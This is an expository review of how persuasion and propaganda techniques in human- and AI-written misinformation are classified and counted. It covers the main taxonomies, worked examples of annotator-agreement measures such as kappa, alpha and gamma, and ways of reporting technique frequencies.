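# Persuasion Techniques in Human-Written and AI-Generated Misinformation: Taxonomies, Annotation Reliability and Frequencies

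## Persuasion techniques, misleading content and the measures used to study them

Persuasion techniques are patterns of wording and argument that writers use to influence readers, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. Researchers who study misinformation mark these techniques in news articles, social media posts and fact-checked claims, then count them to learn how misleading content persuades people. Trained annotators did most of the early marking by hand. Language models now do much of it, and they also generate a growing share of the misleading texts.

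Counts of persuasion techniques depend heavily on definitions and measures. Two studies may report different figures for the appeal to fear because their texts differ, or merely because one counted sentences and the other whole articles.

### Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda

Misinformation, in its broad sense, is false or misleading content, whatever its author intended. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive, for profit or to cause harm. For example, a website that invents a bogus cure to sell pills produces disinformation. A man who then forwards the cure to a worried relative, without meaning to deceive, is spreading misinformation.

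Official definitions of disinformation differ in the intent they require. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic disinformation detection, uses a definition from a European Commission expert group. Under that definition, the content must be false, inaccurate or misleading, and someone must have designed and promoted it to cause public harm or make a profit. The EU CAP Network's *Disinformation and media literacy*, a page for rural organisations, requires an intention to deceive or to secure economic or political gain, and treats public harm as a possible result. A party that plants a false story to win votes, with no money at stake, meets the second definition. It meets the first only if damage to the election counts as a harm the party intended. *Navigating misinformation and disinformation* (Seigneurin, Balagué and Lyubareva, 2025) compared 79 laws, platform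 policies, fact-checking codes and academic papers and found similar differences throughout. The definitions drew on four criteria, which were the quality of the content, intent, risk, and the methods of creation and spread. Which criteria a definition used depended on the interests of the institution that wrote it.

*Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), states that it is often difficult or even impossible to tell deliberate from inadvertent deception. EDMO uses "misinformation" only for the inadvertent kind, so the term does not overlap with "disinformation". For studies that count misleading content, the broad sense of "misinformation", which covers both kinds, works better because annotators can see the text but rarely know the motive. A "disinformation" label in a dataset usually records someone's judgement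 about the source.

Propaganda is communication designed to steer opinion or action towards the sender's goal, whether its facts are true or false. A government poster with accurate casualty figures can be propaganda, while a mistaken rumour that serves nobody's purpose is only misinformation.

### What a persuasion technique is

*News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) defines persuasion techniques as tools and strategies people use to influence others' opinions, or to move them to support an action or adopt a behaviour. It sets out the guidelines for a European project that annotated about 1,000 documents in six languages. Many papers call the same devices "propaganda techniques", as *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) points out, and the two lines of research overlap heavily. A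 taxonomy is a list of techniques with definitions, and most taxonomies arrange the techniques in groups, such as "attack on reputation", which includes name-calling and casting doubt.

A technique is a matter of how a text makes its case, and the truth of the case is a separate matter. Take two invented sentences:

> Measles can kill a child, so get yours vaccinated before term starts.

> The measles vaccine kills more children than measles does, so keep yours away from the clinic.

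The claim about measles in the first sentence is true and the claim about the vaccine in the second is false, but both sentences use the appeal to fear. The European guidelines define this technique as promoting or rejecting an idea through the audience's fear of it or of the alternative. Both sentences qualify because they use a danger to support a recommendation. "Measles can kill a child", standing alone in a medical report, would not qualify. Piskorski and colleagues insist that the text must contain more than a frightening word; it must also state or imply what the fear justifies.

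They also tell annotators not to confuse the task with fact-checking or use outside knowledge when choosing a label. The warning is there because annotators with a background in journalism or fact-checking tended to start verifying the claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, also distinguish how a text communicates from whether it is true. Finding many fear appeals in a collection of false claims therefore shows little unless researchers also count the fear appeals in comparable true claims.

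### Spans, sentences, paragraphs and whole documents

Annotators can attach a label to a few words or to an entire article. The following invented passage has two paragraphs of two sentences each.

> The council voted seven to five on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library. The building needs a new roof.
>
> A heartless gang of bean-counters pushed the plan through. Burglars love an empty building, so every neighbour should fight the closure.

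An annotator might mark three spans, the exact stretches of words that carry a technique. "Heartless gang of bean-counters" is name-calling, "heartless" is loaded language nested inside that longer span, and "Burglars love an empty building" is an appeal to fear. At sentence level, the last two of the four sentences contain a technique. At paragraph level, one of the two paragraphs does. At document level, the passage gets a "yes" for each of the three techniques, and it would get the same three if it contained another page of insults against the council.

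Annotating spans preserves the most information but requires the most decisions, and reasonable people will disagree about where a span starts and ends. Under the European guidelines, annotators should mark the smallest stretch of text that triggers the technique and mark nothing when in doubt. In the guidelines' example, "Russian invasion" is loaded language, but the annotator should leave out "of Ukraine" because it adds no emotional charge.

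The unit of analysis depends on the study's purpose. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset with more than 37,000 labelled spans. The browser assistant highlights sentences for its users. Modzelewski and colleagues ask a language model to give each text a yes or no for each of six groups of techniques.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

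Because the labels require judgement, researchers usually have at least two annotators label the same text independently, and then compare the results. In many projects, a more experienced annotator, called a curator, then merges and corrects the annotators' versions.

Percent agreement, the simplest comparison, is the share of items on which the annotators made the same decision. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 paragraphs, looking for one technique. Each marks it in 10 paragraphs, including 5 that both mark.

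| | B marks it | B leaves it blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A leaves it blank | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two annotators made the same decision on 5 + 85 = 90 paragraphs, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who placed their ten marks at random would be expected to agree on 82% of paragraphs, because the probability that both mark a given paragraph is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the probability that both leave it blank is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

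Cohen's kappa removes this part. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These annotators covered 44% of the distance between the two.

Kappa is only 0.44 despite 90% raw agreement because the technique is rare. In 85 of the 90 agreements, both annotators left the paragraph unmarked, which is almost inevitable with a rare technique. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and the ten disagreements take up ten of the 18 percentage points between that and perfect agreement. The same ten disagreements would lower kappa far less if the technique were common. If each annotator marked 50 paragraphs, 45 of them the same, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise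 to 0.80.

The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdicts of two veterinary examiners who passed or failed the left eyes of 60 dogs for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but only one of those was a fail, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the agreed cases to 27 passes and 26 fails and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

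Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes their objection that kappa's correction for chance assumes annotators always guess. Real annotators often agree because they recognise the category or its absence, so kappa can understate agreement on a rare category. The objection is strong when it takes skill to tell that a category is absent. It is somewhat weaker for persuasion techniques, because annotators need little skill to leave a neutral paragraph, such as one about a roof, unmarked. In the worked example, when one annotator marked the technique, the other also marked it only half the time, which is broadly consistent with kappa.

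Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on graded scales it can penalize small disagreements less than large ones. For two annotators with complete categorical labels, alpha is nearly equivalent to kappa, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls the two mathematically equivalent. In the example, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444, because alpha pools both annotators' labels and adjusts for sample size, while kappa uses each annotator's own rate of marking. The difference can widen when one annotator marks much more often than the other. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.667, which annotators of persuasion techniques often fail to reach.

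Both scores require a fixed list of items to compare, and spans do not provide one. If one annotator marks "heartless gang of bean-counters" and the other only "gang of bean-counters", they have noticed the same insult, though their spans differ. Gamma handles such cases by pairing the annotators' spans to minimize total disagreement, which includes differences in position and label and a penalty for every unpaired span. It then compares that total with the total expected by chance. James cautions that gamma has no accepted scale for what counts as good, so a gamma of 0.5 does not indicate the same quality of annotation as a kappa of 0.5.

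F1 comes from classifier testing. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, recall is the share of true instances found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. To compare two people, researchers treat one annotator's labels as the truth. In the example, precision and recall are both 5 out of 10, so F1 is 0.50. Swapping the annotators' roles swaps precision and recall but does not change F1. F1 ignores items that neither annotator labeled, which suits rare techniques, but it does not correct for chance. If spans must match exactly, the two versions of the bean-counters insult count as a complete miss.

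A classifier's F1 score depends on the unit of text being classified and on how the score is averaged over techniques. Piskorski and colleagues evaluated one classifier on their multilingual news dataset and got an F1 of 0.25 for word fragments, 0.35 for sentences and 0.38 for paragraphs. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so common techniques dominate, whereas macro-F1 gives a rare technique the same weight as a common one such as loaded language. The classifier in the browser assistant has a micro-F1 of about 0.42 and a macro-F1 of about 0.24.

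None of these comparisons between annotators shows that the labels are correct, because two people who learned the same faulty definition can agree perfectly. James draws this distinction between reliability and validity.

### Ways of reporting frequency

Researchers summarise the labels in several ways. Prevalence is the share of texts in which a technique appears at least once. Guo and colleagues report prevalence for groups of strategies in fact-checked claims, and their percentages add up to more than 100 because one claim can use several strategies. Other studies report the average number of labels per article, or a technique's share of all the labels in a corpus. An odds ratio compares two corpora. The odds in each corpus are the number of texts with the technique divided by the number without it, and the ratio is one corpus's odds divided by the other's.

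These figures can rank two corpora differently. For example, corpora A and B might each contain ten articles. In A, six articles contain one fear appeal each. In B, three articles contain four each, and the writers also use many more techniques of other kinds.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with a fear appeal | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | |
| Fear appeals in total | 6 | 12 | |
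| Labels of all techniques | 60 | 240 | |
| Prevalence | 60% | 30% | A |
| Count per article | 0.6 | 1.2 | B |
| Share of all labels | 10% | 5% | A |
| Odds | 6/4 = 1.5 | 3/7 = 0.43 | A |

Prevalence, the share of articles that contain a technique, can rank two corpora differently from the count per article. For example, appeals to fear could appear in twice as large a share of articles in corpus A, while corpus B has twice as many appeals per article. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. Prevalence gives the chance that a reader of one random article encounters the technique, while the count per article gives the average amount they encounter, though long articles inflate it. In the multilingual news dataset, the average French article has 36 labelled spans and the average English one has 17. Length cannot explain this gap, because the English articles are longer.

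The share of all labels is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it depends on how often every other technique is labelled. If annotators had found only 80 labels in corpus B, fear appeals would make up 15% of them and B would rank first, with the same number of fear appeals. Some authors also reweight the shares. Piskorski and colleagues rank casting doubt first in COVID-19 articles after multiplying each technique's share by a factor that favours techniques found in fewer documents. Their ranking therefore shows which techniques are distinctive of a topic, and these are not necessarily the most frequent ones.

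The odds ratio for the two corpora is 1.5 / 0.43 = 3.5, although the prevalence in A is only twice that in B. Readers often take an odds ratio of 3.5 to mean "3.5 times as common", which is a serious overstatement for common techniques. For rare techniques, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of prevalences; for example, prevalences of 2% and 1% give an odds ratio of 2.02. Researchers use odds ratios despite this problem because logistic regression, a standard statistical method, produces odds ratios that can be adjusted for differences in topic or length between the corpora. Logistic regression cannot by itself adjust for labelling errors, which distort all four kinds of figure.

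## How lists of persuasion techniques are built and where they differ

Researchers have built lists of persuasion techniques in two ways. Most started with devices already named by writers on propaganda and logic and looked for them in news articles. A few started with false claims and named the techniques they found. The lists overlap a good deal, but only those drawn from false claims have labels for techniques such as misleading statistics or quotations that the supposed speaker never said.

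### From seven devices to 18 techniques

The best-known early list came from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organisation that set out in 1937 to teach the public to recognise propaganda. It described seven devices:

- **Name-calling** attaches a bad label to a person or idea.
- **Glittering generalities** attach a fine word, such as "freedom", to something the audience should accept.
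- **Transfer** borrows the prestige of something respected, such as a flag or a church.
- **Testimonial** has an admired or hated person speak for or against the idea.
- **Plain folks** presents the speaker as an ordinary person.
- **Card stacking** selects facts, and sometimes falsehoods, to make the best or worst possible case.
- **Bandwagon** tells people that everyone else has already joined.

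*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) listed 18 techniques, with the aim of training a program to find them in English news. This required marking the exact words where each technique began and ended, which the Institute's readers in classrooms and discussion groups did not have to do. Thirteen of the techniques mostly concerned wording and appeal: name-calling, bandwagon, appeal to authority, flag-waving, appeal to fear or prejudice, doubt, slogans, loaded language, repetition, exaggeration or minimisation, obfuscation, thought-terminating clichés, and *reductio ad Hitlerum*, which discredits an idea by linking it to Hitler or another hated figure. The other five were faults of argument: causal oversimplification, the black-and-white fallacy, the straw man, the red herring and whataboutism.

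Da San Martino and colleagues deliberately left card stacking, the selective omission of facts, out of their 18 techniques. They kept only techniques that an annotator can judge from the article itself, and recognising card stacking requires consulting other sources to find out what the writer omitted. The European guidelines follow the same principle by banning the use of outside knowledge. This restriction makes large-scale annotation practical, but it excludes one of the main ways to mislead people with true facts.

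### Later versions of the list

A series of datasets and competitions built on the 18 techniques. Several were part of SemEval, an annual event in which research teams test language-processing systems on the same data.

| Year | Texts | Techniques | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | English news | 18 | Starting list |
| 2020 | English news (SemEval) | 14 | Five techniques merged into two classes, one dropped |
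| 2021 | Memes (SemEval) | 22 | Merged and dropped techniques restored, four added |
| 2023 | News in six languages | 23 | Five added to the original 18, several renamed, all sorted into six groups |
| 2025 | Slavic parliamentary debates and social media | 25 | Two added |

In 2020 the organisers merged whataboutism, the straw man and the red herring into one class and dropped obfuscation, because a classifier cannot learn a technique from a handful of examples. For the same reason, they merged bandwagon with *reductio ad Hitlerum*. The first merger makes rhetorical sense, since all three techniques draw attention away from the point. The second has little justification except rarity. Bandwagon cites the crowd's approval of an idea, while *reductio ad Hitlerum* cites a villain's, so a count of the combined class is almost no help in working out how a text persuades.

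The list had to be extended for memes because pictures can persuade without words. The organisers restored the original 18 techniques and added four: smears, glittering generalities, transfer and the appeal to strong emotions. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two as occurring only in images and the other 20 as possible in either text or images. Glittering generalities and transfer were both devices on the Institute's list, and they kept their original names.

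For their multilingual news dataset, Piskorski and colleagues added five techniques to the earlier 18. Three were appeals (to time, to values and to hypocrisy), and the other two were consequential oversimplification and questioning the reputation. Appeal to hypocrisy came from splitting whataboutism, which in the 2019 list covered both accusing an opponent of hypocrisy and distracting from the topic. The 2023 list keeps whataboutism for the distraction. The two labels still overlap, because the new definition of whataboutism mentions "charging them with hypocrisy". The annotation guidelines separate them by topic. A complaint that the president demands resignations but will not resign himself is an appeal to hypocrisy, because both halves concern the same issue. A complaint that the president, who was never elected, cannot handle the crisis is whataboutism, because it brings in a different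 issue.

The new names were also meant to help annotators, who often relied on a technique's name and neglected its definition. Annotators regularly misunderstood simple ideas with odd names, such as the red herring, so the guidelines give each technique a descriptive name and put the traditional one beside it. Bandwagon became "appeal to popularity", *reductio ad Hitlerum* became "guilt by association", and the thought-terminating cliché became "conversation killer".

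The latest version comes from a competition on parliamentary debates and social media posts, organised by Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025, *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*). This version adds appeal to pity and false equivalence, which treats unequal things as equal. The description of the later Slavic corpus gives no reason for either addition, and neither made much difference to the counts there. False equivalence was the rarest of the 25 techniques, with 74 of 7,412 labels, but Piskorski and colleagues also list it among the hardest to recognise, so annotators may have missed some.

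Other projects use different versions of the list, including a 20-technique version for Arabic tweets, an 11-technique scheme for Polish disinformation, and a shortened one for Ukrainian Telegram posts. A reader who compares counts from two datasets therefore needs to check which version each one uses, as well as the name of the technique. Counts can differ even for the same articles, because Piskorski and colleagues reused the English articles from 2019 and changed some of their labels to fit the new definitions.

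### The six groups

The 23 techniques fall into six groups, which the 25-technique version keeps:

- **Attack on reputation** targets a person, organisation or activity instead of addressing the topic.
- **Justification** supports a statement with an appeal, for example to authority, fear or group pride.
- **Distraction** moves attention away from the main topic or argument.
- **Simplification** makes a problem look simpler than it is, usually by misstating its causes, its consequences or the available choices.
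- **Call** encourages the reader to act or think in a certain way without giving an argument.
- **Manipulative wording** works through emotional, vague or exaggerated language.

If an annotator recognises a kind of technique but cannot decide which one in the group it is, the guidelines allow them to record only the group. The guidelines also provide an "other" label for persuasive passages that fit nowhere else.

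The table defines two or three techniques from each group. The examples come from an imaginary dispute over a town's new parking charge.

| Group | Technique | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name-calling | Labels the target with an insult or a flattering term | "The clipboard tyrants at the town hall" |
| | Guilt by association | Links the target to something the audience detests | "The Stasi kept lists of number plates too." |
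| | Appeal to hypocrisy | Points to a contradiction in the target's conduct | "The councillor behind the charge drives to work." |
| Justification | Appeal to popularity | Cites general agreement as a reason | "Nobody here wants this, so scrap it." |
| | Appeal to fear | Uses a danger to support or reject an idea | "Pensioners will be stranded at home, so vote it down." |
| Distraction | Straw man | Replaces the opponent's argument with a weaker one | "So you think every driver is a criminal." |
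| | Red herring | Introduces an irrelevant topic | "You ask about the charge, but look at our new park." |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification | Gives one cause where there are several | "Shops are closing because of the charge." |
| | False dilemma | Offers two options where there are more | "Either drivers pay or the town chokes." |
| | Consequential oversimplification | Predicts an unlikely chain of consequences | "First they charge for parking, then they ban cars, then they tell you where to live." |
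| Call | Slogan | Uses a short, striking phrase | "Free our streets!" |
| | Conversation killer | Discourages further discussion | "It is what it is." |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language | Uses words with a strong emotional charge | "A savage raid on motorists" |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem larger or smaller than it is | "The worst decision in the town's history" |

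None of these labels implies that the writer is wrong or dishonest. Piskorski and colleagues illustrate the appeal to time, the argument that the moment to act has come, with a passage from Martin Luther King's 1963 speech. Their appeal to authority covers genuine experts as well as irrelevant celebrities, provided the text uses the authority's standing as support and doesn't just name a source. A high count for that label may partly reflect writers who cite relevant experts.

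Labels can also mark techniques used by people the writer quotes. If an article quotes Vladimir Putin defending the invasion of Ukraine with a supposed Nazi threat, annotators should mark an appeal to fear, because Putin is making one. If the article states that Putin uses fear to defend the invasion, they should mark an attack on his reputation. A newspaper that quotes many angry politicians can therefore receive many labels without using the techniques itself.

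Several techniques also overlap by definition. The guidelines describe appeal to hypocrisy and questioning the reputation as types of casting doubt, the straw man as a type of red herring, and the conversation killer as a form of loaded language. Annotators need extra rules to choose between them. For instance, casting doubt concerns competence and credibility, while questioning the reputation concerns morals. Calling someone "the Nazi president" is name-calling, but likening the president's plan to a Nazi plan is guilt by association. A positive value such as liberty counts as an appeal to values when it supports a conclusion, and as loaded language when it only embellishes a description.

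Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025), in *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent*, used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to look for gaps in the definitions of persuasion techniques. Whenever the model's label differed from the annotators', they asked it what was wrong with the definition and how to improve it. The model made 1,038 proposals, half of them for repetition, slogans and name-calling. When the model merged these proposals, the average definition grew from 564 to 1,733 characters, partly because the new text contained many repetitions. Still, the revised definitions improved the F1 scores of two of the three models tested, which suggests that the original wording had left out some of the criteria the annotators were applying.

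### Lists built from misleading content

Guo and colleagues instead tried to derive categories from 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of the claims false or misleading and 4.3% true. The remaining 19.4% had ratings such as "half true" or "missing context".

The coding followed grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers describe their material in detail first and build categories from the descriptions. It had three steps:

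1. **Open coding.** The language model GPT-4o read each claim in its original language and named up to five persuasive tactics, with a reason for each. This produced about 28,000 different tactic codes, which it had used more than 922,000 times in all.
2. **Consolidation.** Two researchers compared the codes with one another and merged them into 48 strategies. The strategies absorbed about 9,600 of the codes and 833,000 of the uses.
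3. **Grouping.** The researchers then arranged the strategies under existing theories of persuasion, in 13 groups.

The consolidation dropped about two thirds of the codes but only about a tenth of all code uses, so most of the dropped codes must have been rare.

Six of the 13 groups come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of social influence: authority, commitment and consistency, liking, scarcity, social proof (the tendency to follow what others do) and unity (the pull of a shared identity). Three cover hiding, manipulating and fabricating information. The last four work through emotion, and each contains a single strategy: emotional appeal, appeal to fear, vivid imagery and conspiracy theory. Cialdini's seventh principle, reciprocity, does not appear. Guo and colleagues suggest that it needs an exchange between people, which a single claim cannot provide.

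The 13 groups cover only 37 of the 48 strategies, leaving out 11 that include the straw man, character assassination and false equivalence. Some placements are debatable. Cherry-picking, the selection of facts that suit a position, is placed under commitment and consistency, on the grounds that it exploits people's wish to stay consistent with what they already believe. It could as easily go under hiding information, since its definition includes ignoring contrary facts. Figures for both groups depend on this choice, so results for the 48 strategies are safer to interpret than results for the 13 groups.

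The list is also less independent of older ones than the procedure suggests. GPT-4o, whose training data included material on rhetoric, supplied the original codes. Many of the final strategies have textbook names, such as "bandwagon effect", "false dichotomy" and "strawman argument". The claims determined which strategies stayed on the list and how common each one was, but the vocabulary came largely from the same tradition as the other lists.

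Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a human check of GPT-4o's labels, such as a sample of claims that people labelled independently, or an agreement score for the two researchers who merged the codes. Guo and colleagues cite Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), who found that ChatGPT labelled texts better than paid crowd workers, but those tasks, such as labelling relevance and stance, had far fewer categories. The supplement tests whether strategies combine in similar ways across 15 languages and under different statistical settings, but those tests would not expose a consistent mistake. For example, if GPT-4o treated every mention of an official as an appeal to authority in both Arabic and Spanish, the patterns would still match.

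*Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation* (Kamali, Romain and colleagues, 2024) covers only health misinformation and takes its categories from earlier research on that subject. They include the use of personal anecdotes as evidence, distrust of governments or drug companies, and the misuse of scientific evidence. Human experts marked these strategies in health texts. Kamali and colleagues then used the strategies as an intermediate step in automatic detection, so that each verdict could come with a reason.

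A specialised scheme like this can be more informative within its field. Under the European list, an attack on a vaccine manufacturer and an attack on a mayoral candidate may both be "casting doubt", while the health scheme has a category for the first. But much of the health scheme doesn't apply to other subjects, since distrust of drug companies has little to do with claims about a rigged election.

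### How the two kinds of list match

Guo and colleagues compared their 48 strategies with the 23 European techniques, using the published definitions. They found a counterpart for 20 of the 23.

| Match | Number | Examples (European technique → strategy) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13 | Appeal to popularity → bandwagon effect; false dilemma → false dichotomy; appeal to time → urgency |
| Partial | 7 | Loaded language → emotional appeal; name-calling → character assassination or stereotyping; whataboutism → false equivalence |
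| None | 3 | Appeal to hypocrisy; red herring; conversation killer |

Some of the direct matches are loose. One pairs casting doubt with "appeal to suspicion", which means hinting at hidden motives or conspiracies without evidence. The European guidelines' first example of casting doubt is a candidate asking whether an opponent is ready to be mayor, which implies no hidden motive. Another pairs exaggeration or minimisation with "exaggeration", although the definition of "exaggeration" does not include playing things down.

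The partial matches matter more when comparing frequencies. Loaded language depends on word choice, but an emotional appeal can also describe a distressing scene in plain words, such as "the child waited at the school gate until dark". Guo and colleagues find emotional appeals in 65% of the claims they analyzed, but that figure is not directly comparable with a count of loaded language in news articles.

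The gaps are larger in the other direction. Guo and colleagues name 15 strategies that have no European counterpart, and these fall into two sets.

Ten techniques concern the handling of facts: fabrication, unverified claims, cherry-picking, lack of context, misrepresentation, misleading statistics, partial truth, misleading headlines, false attribution and historical revisionism. Annotators usually need outside information to recognise them, because the text alone doesn't show, for example, whether the writer chose a misleading baseline for a percentage.

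The other five are specificity, scientific jargon, anecdotal evidence, vivid imagery and conspiracy theory. Annotators could often recognise these from the text alone. For example, they could identify a story about the writer's cousin as an anecdote, or a passage about secret rulers as a conspiracy theory, without checking whether it is true. The rule against outside knowledge therefore does not explain why these techniques are missing from the European list. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the material: news can contain propaganda without being false, while fact-checked claims often distort or imitate evidence.

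That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the European annotators did notice missing facts. Piskorski and colleagues report that some annotators labelled a passage as simplification when it left out relevant information. The project treated this as an error, because simplification covers only certain patterns of reasoning, such as naming one cause where there are several. These annotators had noticed something close to "lack of context", but the project gave them no label for it. Its absence from the European data therefore reflects the project's rules and is weak evidence of how often news writers leave things out.

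### One false claim under both schemes

The following claim is invented:

> Harvard doctors admit the new flu jab tripled heart attacks in a month. Ministers who refuse the jab themselves are hiding the figures. Don't let your mother be next.

Suppose the doctors had recorded three heart attacks among 90,000 vaccinated patients, compared with one the month before, and had concluded that the vaccine was not responsible. Suppose also that the ministers had published the figures and been vaccinated. The table shows how each scheme's definitions would apply.

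| Words | 23 European techniques | 48 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| "Harvard doctors admit" | Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority; false attribution |
| "tripled heart attacks in a month" | Causal oversimplification | Misleading statistics; false causality |
| "Ministers who refuse the jab themselves" | Appeal to hypocrisy | No counterpart |
| "are hiding the figures" | Casting doubt or questioning the reputation | Conspiracy theory |
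| "Don't let your mother be next" | Appeal to fear | Appeal to fear |

The European labels describe the rhetoric well. They identify who is under attack, which words make the claim persuasive, and the charge of hypocrisy, which none of the 48 strategies covers. But they miss the two central deceptions, which are that the doctors concluded the opposite of what the claim reports and that "tripled" refers to a rise from one case to three. The accusation of a cover-up could also fit either of two labels. Because it attacks the ministers' morals, it belongs by definition under questioning the reputation, but the guidelines put a similar French phrase, about the "pharmaceutical complex" hiding things about vaccinations, under casting doubt.

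The 48 strategies cover both deceptions and the conspiracy. But the table contains six of them, and GPT-4o could name at most five per claim, so it would have to leave out at least one. Emotional appeal, the most common strategy, would also be a candidate for one of the five labels. The labels apply to the whole claim, so the data would not show which words prompted them. To justify "false attribution" or "misleading statistics", GPT-4o would need information about the Harvard figures or would have to guess.

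Now suppose the doctors really had found a large increase caused by the vaccine, and the ministers really had refused the jab and hidden the figures. The text would still contain the appeals to authority, hypocrisy and fear, because its wording would be the same. It would no longer contain "false attribution" or "misleading statistics", because their definitions require the claim to mislead. Researchers can therefore use the European techniques to test whether false texts are written differently from true ones. Strategies such as false attribution are less suited to this test, because they will be more common in false texts partly by definition, however similar the style.

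## How far human annotators agree

Trained annotators using the same list of techniques often mark different passages in the same article. In the two best-documented news corpora, annotators working independently agreed poorly, and the published labels came from discussions they held afterwards.

### The first corpus, before and after discussion

Da San Martino and colleagues (2019) had professional annotators label their 451 English news articles with the 18 techniques. They ruled out crowd workers because the definitions take a long time to learn. Early trials had also shown that the average annotator rarely recognises propaganda in a text that matches their own beliefs.

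The professionals also struggled to agree in a pilot, where four of them independently marked six articles and reached a gamma, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on spans, of only 0.31. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which the two annotators who had independently marked an article met with a consolidator to discuss every instance and settle a final version. Two such teams each covered about 220 articles, and the work took 395 hours.

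| Comparison | Gamma, spans only | Gamma, spans with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1: the two annotators with each other | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Team 2: the two annotators with each other | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Team 1: each annotator with the final version | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Team 2: each annotator with the final version | 0.76 and 0.42 | 0.74 and 0.39 |

The lower rows compare each annotator with a final version that the same annotator helped to write, not with an independent annotation, so some agreement is built in. If two annotators each mark ten different passages and the final version keeps all 20, each annotator has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 against the final version. Each therefore gets an F1 of 0.67, even though the two had no passages in common.

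The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a study of fallacy detection, describes the 2019 result as agreement that rose from 0.26 to 0.60 with a reconciliation step. Some later corpora report only agreement between annotators and the final labels. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), which extended the English corpus to 536 articles, gives an average gamma of 0.6. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic and English corpus of about 48,000 short texts, reports 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English. These scores are the same kind of figure as the 0.39 to 0.74 in the lower rows, so they do not show that the Arabic annotators agreed with one another twice as well as the 2019 annotators did.

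In the 2019 corpus, requiring the labels to match as well as the spans lowered gamma by only 0.02 to 0.06, so most disagreement arose because one annotator marked a passage that the other left blank. The first stage produced 11,122 of these single markings. The final version kept 5,921 (53%), and the other 5,201 were discarded in discussion. Annotators therefore marked too much nearly as often as they missed an instance, although Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that missed instances were the usual problem. The share kept ranged from 31% for one annotator to 70% for another.

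The final corpus contains 7,485 labels. If each retained marking by a single annotator became one label, about four in five labels were first marked by only one of the two annotators.

### The six-language campaign

*Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) examines agreement in the European project that produced the multilingual news dataset. About 40 annotators applied the 23 techniques to roughly 1,600 articles in six languages and produced about 37,000 labelled spans. All the annotators were native or near-native speakers, and about 80% had annotated similar texts before. They read a 60-page guide, took online multiple-choice exercises, labelled practice documents and discussed them with the organisers.

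At least two annotators worked on each article independently. The organisers sent each pair a weekly report of their conflicting labels and held regular meetings about difficult cases. Agreement still stayed well below the usual threshold.

| Group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All annotators | 0.342 |
| Stronger annotators | 0.415 |
| Weaker annotators | 0.250 |
| Two curators | 0.588 |
| Recommended minimum | 0.667 |

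An alpha of 0.342 means that annotators disagreed about two thirds as often as they would have by chance. All these scores measure agreement before curation, so they indicate how much work the curators had to do but do not directly measure the quality of the published dataset.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski use the curators' score as a rough estimate of that quality, assuming that curators are at least as consistent when curating as when annotating. According to Piskorski and colleagues, who describe the dataset, this score of 0.588 comes from Italian alone, the only language with two curators. The organisers had also chosen curators partly for their high scores on agreement with others.

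Narrower tasks tend to produce higher agreement. Helwe and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.79 from a project in which workers looked only for personal attacks, and 0.515 from one in which annotators looked for eight fallacies, one at a time. The 23-technique task is harder because annotators must search for all the techniques at once and decide where each instance begins and ends.

Recent corpora do not show clearly whether agreement has improved. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.63 between pairs of annotators for 20 techniques in Indian news. The test covered only 20 articles with 46 spans, and the researchers made this sample harder than average by including ambiguous cases. F1 also does not correct for chance agreement, so 0.63 is not comparable with the European alpha.

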